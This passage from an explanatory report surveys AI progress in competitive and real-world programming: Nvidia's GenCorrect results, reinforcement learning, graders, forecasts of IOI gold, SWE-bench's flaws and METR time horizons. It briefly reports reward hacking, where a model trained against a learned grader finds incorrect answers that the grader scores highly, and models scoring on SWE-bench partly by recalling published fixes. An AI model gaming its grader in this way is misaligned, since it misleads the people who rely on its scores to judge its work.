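For example, suppose the system has picked program A, and programs B, C and D have similarities to A of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. It picks C next because C is farthest from A, at a distance of 0.7 (1 minus the similarity). If D has a similarity of 0.8 to C and B has a similarity of 0.2, the system then picks D, because D is 0.2 away from its nearest picked program and B is only 0.1 away from its nearest. After picking ten such centres, the system assigns every other candidate to the most similar centre and submits the most complete-looking program from each of the ten groups.

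The system estimates whether a program is correct only from the IOI's subtask scores. It keeps the best score so far on every subtask. In the next round, the model receives these scores, the maximum scores and several earlier programs, including the strongest overall and one that helps with the largest remaining gap. It is told to choose one subtask that still lacks points and write a program for it, borrowing from the earlier programs or ignoring them.

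Variety matters because ten different programs are more likely to solve different subtasks than ten versions of the same idea, which would probably earn the same points and give the model no new information. Once different subtasks are solved, the model can leave them alone or combine their solutions.

Other teams have also found that revising programs improves results. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed a small model the official verdicts on its earlier submissions, and the model narrowly reached gold level on the 2025 IOI. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared revision with fresh attempts, allowing the same amount of generated text for each. Their model solved about 49% of 456 hard contest problems when it criticised and revised one program, against 45% when it wrote several independently and chose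 among them. Further revision raised the share solved to about 55% before it stopped helping, and running 16 chains of revision in parallel raised it to 61%.

### What each stage added at Nvidia

Ficek and colleagues tested their two models on the 2025 IOI problems after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked answers, comes before GenCorrect. For this stage, the team collected 22,000 contest problems and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write 1.2 million solutions with their reasoning for the small model to learn from.

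| Stage | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
| After supervised fine-tuning, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 | – |
| After one round of GenCorrect | 361 | 344 |
| After five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |

The small model gained 150 points from fine-tuning, 11 from reinforcement learning and 177 from GenCorrect. After fine-tuning, it scored 280 with one attempt, whereas it had previously needed 200 attempts, all of them submitted, to score 272.

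GenCorrect submits only 10 of 200 programs in its first round, and this selection still loses many points. The small model scores 361 but would score 461 if it could submit all 200, while the large model scores 344 but would score 505. The large model therefore starts behind even though it writes better programs, and it moves ahead only once it has feedback. After five rounds, both models score about as much as they would by submitting 200 independent attempts. They make only 50 submissions, but may write up to 1,000 programs.

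The quality of the worked answers also matters. For the 2026 IOI, the team replaced the large model's teacher with GLM-5.2, which scores higher and writes shorter solutions. This raised the large model's single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 304 to about 356, a bigger gain than reinforcement learning had given the small model. The team then stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which reduced the score by about 40 points but let the model write programs 3.7 times as fast. They judged that GenCorrect would gain more from the extra candidates than it would lose from the lower single-attempt score.

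The size of these contributions depends on the order of the stages, because a later stage can only fix what earlier ones have left. *RefineRL* (2026) measured a similar overlap between the gains from two methods on the 2024 IOI, using a much smaller model. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's score from 90 to 109, and a procedure for revising programs did the same on its own. Using both raised the score to only 117.

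### Why reinforcement learning added so little

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains the algorithm that Nvidia also used, in a slightly different version. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem. In Nvidia's version, a program earns a reward of 1 if it gets full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's formula then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

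advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 programs pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

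This makes it hard to learn from the problems that matter most. At a success rate of 2%, 72% of groups contain no correct program. Easy problems waste effort too, so Yang and colleagues dropped those that another model had solved in all eight attempts, which left only 3,500 problems.

Ficek and colleagues suggest that their gain was small partly for this reason and partly because fine-tuning had already made the model strong. They add that an answer can run to 255,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the only feedback is a pass or fail at the end. That result gives little information about which of the many steps went wrong.

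Their training was also short. They chose the model after 39 steps of 1,024 programs each, or about 40,000 programs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning without worked answers, for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, though these also covered mathematics and other subjects. R1-Zero reached the 80th percentile on Codeforces. But a weak starting model did not by itself lead to large gains. When Nvidia skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to its original small model, the score rose by only about 19 points in 30 steps.

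OpenAI credits reinforcement learning with most of its progress. Its models' Codeforces ratings rose from 808 for GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, to 1258 for an early version of o1, 1673 for o1 and 2724 for o3. In OpenAI's cleanest comparison, continuing to train o1 on programming problems added a modest 134 points. The jump from o1 to o3 is much larger, but OpenAI says less about what changed.

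The two laboratories' findings are compatible because OpenAI was building a skill that no available model had, while Nvidia could copy it from DeepSeek's model, which takes fewer resources than developing it from scratch. If that model learned to reason as R1 did, part of Nvidia's 150-point gain from fine-tuning is due to DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Even R1-Zero may have learned partly from another laboratory's models, since DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

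Other studies report mixed results from reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested small mathematics models that had first learned from R1's answers and found that most did not improve meaningfully with further reinforcement learning. In *DRIVE* (2025), by contrast, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised the success rate on recent Codeforces problems by about 7 percentage points from 11.5%, a relative gain of 58%.

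Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve with enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that it only improved reliability in mathematics, and found a very similar pattern in programming. Zhang and colleagues found that it let their model solve new problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the model could solve about 57% to 59% of the problems before reinforcement learning on writing programs, and about 73% after it. The results may differ because the 2025 paper's models were smaller (7 and 14 billion parameters, against 36 billion) and had less space to reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest that programming offers more room for discovery than mathematics, but that seems a weaker explanation because the 2025 paper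 tested programming too.

### Why everything depends on a grader

All these methods need a way to run programs and check whether they work. AlphaCode runs programs and discards those that fail, o1-ioi and GenCluster group programs by their outputs, GenCorrect learns from subtask scores, and reinforcement learning needs a reward. Reliable tests are scarce even for contest problems. Of Nvidia's 22,000 problems, only about 4,000 had tests reliable enough for reinforcement learning, and 3,219 of those ran fast enough.

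A grader with too few tests accepts wrong programs. DeepMind's researchers checked by hand one accepted program for each of 50 problems that a model had apparently solved. With the original tests, about 12 per problem, 62% of these programs were wrong. The researchers created more tests by altering existing inputs, keeping an altered input only if 30 correct programs gave the same output, so the method works only for problems that people have already solved many times. With about 200 tests per problem, and after removing problems that still had too few, the share of wrong programs fell to 4%, though many of the other accepted programs were too slow.

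DeepSeek has tried to get around this with a learned grader. In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), the company trained a model to predict test results and found that its predictions made a better reward than the results themselves, because some problems had too few tests. Seven months later, *DeepSeek-R1* rejected learned rewards for reasoning tasks because, over a long training run, a model finds incorrect answers that the learned grader scores highly.

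Models can learn to check programs, but they also need a grader to learn from. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 160,000 programs that a computer had already marked right or wrong by running them, and the model then classified about 89% of programs correctly. This was not accurate enough to replace the tests, since choosing among eight programs by the model's verdicts solved about 48% of problems, while perfect choices would have solved 54%.

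The method is even harder to apply to ordinary software, because running its tests can be slow or impossible. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because evaluation took too long, and it reports that R1 improved little over its predecessor on those tasks. When Yang and colleagues trained their model to repair real code, most of the examples lacked an environment to run the code in, so they had another language model grade the repairs.

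## Forecasts of Olympiad-level programming and how they fared

Most recorded forecasts made before 2025 expected AI to progress more slowly in programming than it did. How far off they were depends largely on what counts as success. One forecast of a gold medal at the IOI was about a year late if a replay counts, but six months early if the AI has to beat every student.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

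Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They asked about writing a short Python program, a much easier task than contest programming, but not about contests themselves. The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), had 352 respondents who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 36 of them estimated when AI could do this task. The AI had to write concise, efficient and readable code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, given only a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work. The task counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

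The forecast depends on how one combines the replies. Some researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others estimated the chance of success within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's replies and averaged the curves, which put the 50% point 8.2 years away, in 2024. Levermore (2023) instead took the median replies of the first group, which were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% (in 2026) and 20 years for 90%.

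The later surveys have the same problem. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* uses median replies, while 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, takes its dates from a chart of the averaged curves.

| Survey | 50% date from averaged curves | 50% date from median replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2024 | 2026 |
| 2022 | about 2027 | 2025 |
| 2023 | about 2025 | – |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date moved three years later by one method and one year earlier by the other, so the surveys don't show whether researchers became more or less optimistic about this task. By either method, researchers in the summer of 2022 still expected the task to be achieved in the future, but Alexander judges that AI had achieved it in 2021, the year of Codex.

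The date then moved about two years earlier in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but this hardly explains the change, because respondents from the old and new venues differed by only 0.4 years on this task. Taken alone, the shift is uncertain. Among respondents who named years, the date moved about 2.5 years earlier, with a 95% interval from 0.7 years later to 5.7 years earlier. But the shift fits a broader pattern, since the dates for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier.

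People also disagree about when AI met the milestone. Levermore counts it as met by February 2023, while 80,000 Hours says perhaps 2023 and definitely 2024. Part of the difficulty, discussed in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, is whether training data counts as something the system was "given". Codex had trained on public code that included quicksort, so it arguably had much more to go on than a specification and some examples. The opposing view is that "given" refers only to what the system receives after training. The wording suits the older kind of program synthesis from examples, and language models reached the same result in an unanticipated way.

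The averaged curves in the 2016 forecast therefore matched the latest of these dates exactly, while the median reply was five years later than the earliest.

Levermore also scored the whole 2016 survey with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21 on 32 milestones. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it to take two-thirds as long. They therefore did not expect AI progress in general to be slower than it was.

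They did much worse on the Python task. Levermore scored forecasts 5.5 years after the survey and rounded down to the nearest probability the researchers had given, here 10%, for an error of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Drawing a straight line between 10% at 3 years and 50% at 10 years is less harsh, but still gives only 24% and an error of 0.57. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in coding and text generation, and slower in games and robotics.

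### A gold medal at the IOI

Metaculus, a forecasting website where users submit probabilities or dates and earn points for accuracy, opened the question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (Metaculus, 2022) in September 2022. When 40 people had made forecasts, apparently in late 2024, the median forecast was 25 February 2026. The last median, from 42 forecasters, was 28 November 2025, with the middle half of the probability between March 2025 and December 2026. Metaculus then settled on 3 February 2025 as the date of the event, before that range began.

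The event was OpenAI's paper on o3's gold-level replay of the 2024 IOI. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, a prediction market tied to the Metaculus question, lists rules that show why a replay could count:

- The AI has the same time as a human contestant, with no other limit on computation.
- It competes under substantially the same conditions, including the rules for judging submissions, and cannot query the internet.
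- It has no access to the problems beforehand, and outsiders should have reasonable grounds to believe this.
- The problems come from the most recent IOI.

These rules do not require the AI to compete live. The 2024 contest was still the most recent one in February 2025, so the o3 result qualified. If OpenAI had published the same result after the 2025 contest, it would have been too late to qualify.

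Other reasonable criteria give other dates:

| What counts as success | First met | Against the median of 25 February 2026 | Against the median of 28 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score in a replay of the latest IOI | February 2025 (o3) | Forecast about 13 months late | About 10 months late |
| Gold-level score in a live run | August 2025 (OpenAI) | About 6 months late | About 3 months late |
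| Above the best human in a live run | August 2026 (Nvidia, unsupervised) | About 6 months early | About 9 months early |

The Metaculus question covered only gold, so the last row doesn't count against the forecasters. But it matters to anyone who cites the 2025 date as when AI caught up with the best human contestants.

The forecasters also look better if they had a live contest in mind. The IOI takes place once a year, so AI could not have won a live medal between August 2025 and the following February. A median of 25 February 2026 would then mean roughly even odds of gold at the 2025 IOI, which is a respectable forecast given that AI did win gold there.

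In its market on whether the same event would happen before 2027, Manifold also dropped a requirement that the AI be published before the olympiad. That rule would have excluded o3, which OpenAI had not released by the time of the 2024 contest.

Deadlines also affected how the questions resolved. A Manifold market on gold before 2025, with about 245 traders, resolved "no" on 1 January 2025, five weeks before the date Metaculus later chose. OpenAI must have run the replay before writing it up, possibly in 2024, so a market that went by the date of the run could have resolved "yes".

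### Solving 80% of problems at the first try

An older Metaculus question, *When will an AI be able to solve over 80%* (2021), asks when a first attempt will be enough for more than four in five "competition-level" programming problems. It opened in June 2021 and was still open in autumn 2025. At one point its 140 forecasters had a median prediction of 5 April 2027. By October 2025 there were 141 forecasters and the median had moved to 26 May 2027, according to the list of related questions beside RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024).

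Taken literally, the question was already nearly answered. At the ICPC final in September 2025, OpenAI's first submission was correct on eleven of twelve problems, or 92%. Willison quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the reasoning system itself selected which answers to submit, without machinery built for the contest. A system that chooses among several private attempts has arguably had more than one try, but GLM-5.2 passed 80% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 with a single attempt per problem.

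The likely reason for the delay is that the question refers to a particular benchmark. "Competition-level" is the name of the hardest category in APPS, a collection of programming problems that researchers published a month before the question opened. A forecaster then has to predict several things besides the ability of AI:

- Someone has to run a strong model on the old benchmark and publish the score. Laboratories have little reason to do so once they report results on newer and harder tests.
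- The tests have to be good enough. If some of them reject correct programs, for instance on problems with several valid answers, even a perfect programmer may score below 80%.
- Metaculus has to accept the result even though the problems, and many published solutions, have been on the internet for years and are probably in the training data.

Forecasts on such a question can move later even while AI improves, because each month without a qualifying score rules out an early date and leaves the remaining probability on later ones. Between the two versions of this forecast, the date by which forecasters gave a 25% chance moved from 21 July to 27 September 2025, about as far as the median. This shift seems to reflect the passing of time more than the 141 forecasters reconsidering the evidence.

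### Two predictions from OpenAI

In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its then chief product officer, Kevin Weil, predicted that AI would lead competitive programming by the end of the year. Their forecast was much bolder than the Metaculus median, which put even a gold medal near the end of 2025.

The forecasts were right about the ICPC, where OpenAI's system outscored every team in September, but wrong about the IOI, where five students finished ahead of OpenAI in August. They were also wrong about both AtCoder finals, since OpenAI came second in one and could not yet compete in the other.

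AI systems later won both AtCoder finals in July 2026 and outscored every student at the IOI in August. The two executives were therefore wrong about three of the four contests at their deadline, but by less than eight months in each case. Their forecasts were among the few covered here that predicted success too early.

80,000 Hours says that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have recently been among the most accurate forecasters, but that they have been too optimistic and have an incentive to exaggerate. Altman and Weil could presumably see results that Metaculus users could not. A reader in early 2025 could not tell how much of their confidence came from those results and how much from wanting to promote their company.

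### Why most forecasters were too slow

Alexander suggests that many experts pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Someone who thinks a task is hard but possible might say "six years" whenever asked. Their predicted date would then be six years later in a 2022 survey than in a 2016 one. If experts were predicting a specific date, it would stay the same unless they learned something new. In his comparison of the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved by three years, halfway between these cases.

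That habit made forecasts only slightly less accurate in 2016 but much less accurate in 2022. Alexander's judges considered nine of the 2022 survey's milestones met. All nine came earlier than the median forecast, and eight came before the date by which the researchers had given them even a 10% chance. Some had already been met when the survey took place, so respondents may have thought they were trick questions. But ChatGPT met five milestones about three months after the survey ended, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

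The survey's format may have made this worse. Respondents who had to give probabilities at fixed dates were usually asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. A researcher who believed that AI could already write quicksort could only say so by answering close to 100% for all three. Grace and colleagues found that this format produced systematically later dates in both 2022 and 2023.

It was also hard to predict from public results how fast contest scores would rise. OpenAI's o1-ioi fell far short of gold when it competed live at the 2024 IOI, but only months later the company reported that o3 had passed the gold threshold on the same problems. A forecaster extrapolating from AlphaCode, AlphaCode 2 and o1-ioi would have had only three systems to compare, tested in two kinds of contest without a common scale.

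Metaculus users seem to forecast AI less well than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that estimates how likely an event is from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions but by only 0.88 points on those about AI, though the AI questions may have been harder.

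The tendency of forecasts to be too late depends partly on which ones are examined. Someone who looks up old predictions about things AI can now do will find more that were too late than someone who checks a list drawn up in advance. Levermore used such a list and found no general bias in the 2016 survey. The researchers surveyed had expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by about 2020, but it still had not when Alexander wrote.

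### What small numbers do to the record

Few people took part in most of these forecasts. With 36 randomly chosen respondents, a 95% interval for the median opinion of the whole field runs roughly from the 12th-ranked answer to the 25th, which is wide when researchers disagree by decades. With the 250 or so replies per task in 2023, the interval covers only about the middle eighth of the answers. Forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold choose their own questions, so having more of them would not make the group representative.

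Thin markets can also disagree with one another and fail to reflect news. On 31 January 2025, a Manifold market with about ten traders put the chance of IOI gold before 2026 at 84%. The last Metaculus median implied a little over 50% for the same event under the same criteria. On 23 February, almost three weeks after the date Metaculus eventually assigned to the event, the Manifold price was still only 87%. A trader later pointed out the o3 result and complained that nobody on the site had noticed it. Manifold settled the market on 18 April, when it had 27 traders.

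RyanBeck asked forecasters whether an AI would win a Codeforces contest in 2024, an outcome that was easy to check. The 489 who answered put the chance at about 1%, and no AI won. This one success is weak evidence of their skill, because a forecast of 10% would have looked almost as good.

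## Tests built from real software work

Ordinary software work has no grader like a contest's, so researchers testing AI on it have to build one from the records programmers leave. The best-known such test uses old bug reports.

### How a repaired bug becomes a test

On an open-source project, someone who finds a bug usually files an "issue", a written description of what goes wrong. A programmer then submits a repair as a pull request, a proposed change to the code base, and often adds tests that would catch the bug if it came back. SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns that history into an exam:

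1. The researchers collect merged pull requests that resolve an issue and also change the project's tests.
2. They restore the code to its state just before the repair and run the new tests. At least one has to fail on the old code and pass once the human repair is in place.
3. An AI system receives the old code and the text of the issue, and edits the code. It does not see the tests.
4. The system succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do.

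The last condition catches repairs that break something else. The team narrowed about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects to 2,294 problems. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

This is much closer to a programmer's job than an olympiad task is. The system has to find the fault in a large codebase that other people wrote, working from whatever a user typed into a form. But the hidden tests are based on one repair, which can make them unfair. Suppose the online shop's issue had read "refunds on discounted orders are wrong", and the programmer who fixed it had divided the voucher between the items by price. The test would then expect a refund of $18 for the returned scarf. A system that refunded $10, because the coat alone didn't qualify for the voucher, would fail even though it had done what the issue asked.

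### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024. It hired 93 professional developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, discarded 68% for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults, and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, about twice its score on the original.

For the next year and a half, laboratories put this number at the top of their announcements. The best score was about 64% in April 2025 and 75% when GPT-5 came out that August, according to a commenter in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% in November.

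In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the score, for two reasons. The first was that flaws in the test itself caused many of the remaining failures. Its engineers examined 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that were missing from the issue. For example, the tests for a problem from the code-checking tool Pylint called a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not requested in the issue.

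The second reason was that models had been trained on the answers. The projects and their repairs are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair, or specific details of the problem, for some of the tasks.

In its audit, OpenAI considered about 82 of the 500 problems (16%) flawed, so a score much above 84% is hard to explain by programming skill alone. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. The model therefore failed about 30 problems and must have passed at least 50 of those OpenAI considered flawed. It may have guessed the projects' conventions correctly or remembered the published fixes, and the score would be the same either way.

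OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. It has 1,865 problems from 41 code bases, and the reference fixes average 107 lines across four files. Scale AI addressed both complaints. It had people rewrite the descriptions to include the requirements and names that the tests rely on. To limit leaks, it chose public projects with licences that discourage commercial copying, kept one group of problems private, and bought access to start-ups' private code for another.

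| Test | Date | System | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 75% |
| SWE-bench Verified | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | September 2025 | GPT-5 | 23.3% |
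| SWE-bench Pro, public part | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% |

Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from under a quarter to over three quarters in seven months, so it too is leaving less room to measure improvement. Laboratories have already moved on to other tests. The launch graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 include one called Frontier Code 2.0. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that on most of those graphs, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models reach similar scores, but OpenAI's do so at a much lower price.

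### What maintainers would merge

Even a fair test checks only the code's behaviour, but a project's maintainers also care whether they can maintain the code afterwards. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference between passing the tests and satisfying maintainers in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, decided whether they would merge each one, and gave their main reason for each rejection. Because maintainers are inconsistent, METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR scaled the agents' results to that baseline, so a model gets an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers accept 34% of its changes.

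After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Their scores were on average about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones and rose 9.6 points a year more slowly across successive models. Maintainers could choose among three reasons for rejecting a change: it did not fix the bug, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) emphasizes poor quality and disregard for the project's conventions.

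The study has several limits. The agents had one attempt, but they could have revised a refused change after reading the reviewers' comments, as human contributors do. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the newest is about a year old. Four maintainers is a very small sample, and some businesses, unlike open-source projects, don't have reviewers who read every change carefully. The study still shows that a SWE-bench score from that period can't be read as the share of bugs an agent would have fixed to the owner's satisfaction.

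### Measuring difficulty in human hours

Percentage scores on different tests are hard to compare. METR instead measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability. Task length is the working time a skilled human needs. This measure can place GPT-2 and a 2026 model on the same scale, though no single set of questions would suit both.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and has them attempt most of its tasks under the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of two hours and eight hours give four. METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

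probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × d)),

where d is the number of times one would have to double the task's length to reach the 50% horizon, and b is the slope. A task of exactly that length has d = 0 and a probability of 50%. Each halving of the task adds 1 to d.

The slope determines how much shorter a task must be before the agent becomes dependable. Take a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6. Success 80% of the time means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The task must therefore be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings shorter, which is about a fifth of the length, or 8 hours. The same curve gives these lengths for stricter standards:

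| Required success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
| 95% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 99% | 12 minutes |

The last two rows are calculated rather than measured, because METR does not publish horizons at those levels. To measure them, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the estimate.

The slope varies between actual models. GPT-5's horizons, which tdo took from METR's report, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, implying a slope of nearly 0.6. For Claude Opus 4.5, three months later, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a slope of about 0.4. The 50% horizon doubled, but the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes.

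Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, bases his main objection on this gap. When METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours on its chart in May 2026, Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar for anything people depend on, and that those who thought the model had "broken" the chart would find plenty of room left on it at 80% or 95%. He is right about what businesses need, but whether a 50% success rate is useless depends on how easily someone can tell good results from bad ones, which is the same selection problem the contest systems faced. Without thorough tests to filter out the failures, a team has to read everything the model produces.

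### What the hours leave out

METR cautions that a horizon of eight hours does not mean an agent can do a programmer's full day of work. Its contractors start each task without prior context, and someone who already knows the code would often finish much sooner. METR therefore thinks two hours on its scale is better understood as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. An agent's success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

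The tasks are also tidier than most work. One of METR's published examples asks for functions that match incoming payments and avoid duplicates across time zones and currencies, which is similar to the shop's refund problem. People took 23 hours 37 minutes on average. But Marcus points out in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the full specification runs to 3,000 words. Its writer had already settled the questions that the shop manager's single sentence left open, so the horizon doesn't measure how well the agent handles that part of the work.

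Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reject using human time as a measure of difficulty. Contest results give this view some support, since AI systems solved problems that no finalist could and struggled with others that people solved. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. He also lists differences METR had acknowledged between its tasks and real work: a computer can score every task, no one else is involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

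These objections count more against the absolute numbers than against the trend. If every task took a real expert a fifth of the stated time, each horizon would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would not change. But the trend does depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, GPT-4's horizon fell by as much as 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though both estimates used mostly the same models.

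By then the collection was also too easy. Only 31 of the tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks are also expensive to time. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and few good programmers can take a month off to try it. From May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

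### METR's update of November 2026

METR published a new version of its task collection on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old collection, as well as more open-ended ones. They also say, in the second half of their title, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

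On tasks that a computer can check, growth in the length of task AI can finish has not slowed. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate gives a tenfold increase in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR first published in March 2025. If the working week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures normally are, then by the example above the same model would be 80% reliable on tasks of about one working day.

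Models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR's earlier evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, in September (METR, 2026), also included a collection of rated conceptual arguments, alongside a contest in training a small language model quickly on a fixed budget.

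The models' judgement is also improving. A year earlier, METR rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". According to Faisal, no model clears the bar, so the margin must be thin. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain difficult to establish. Each result needs an expert's opinion, which makes data scarce, and nobody can say how many hours of good judgement separate one grade from the next.

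Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning depends on a grader, which is hard to supply when success is ill-defined or slow to show, as in choosing a research direction. Much of software design has the same problem. An online shop's way of storing orders may look fine at first but cause trouble two years later, when the shop starts selling in a second currency.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar shortfall with a much simpler method. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

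### Tasks done inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have better evidence than any outside test, because their staff give agents real work all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

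This is well below what a horizon of a working week would suggest. It also varies a great deal with the type of work. The rates below combine OpenAI's introduction with two further figures from an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
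| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train or test models in | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

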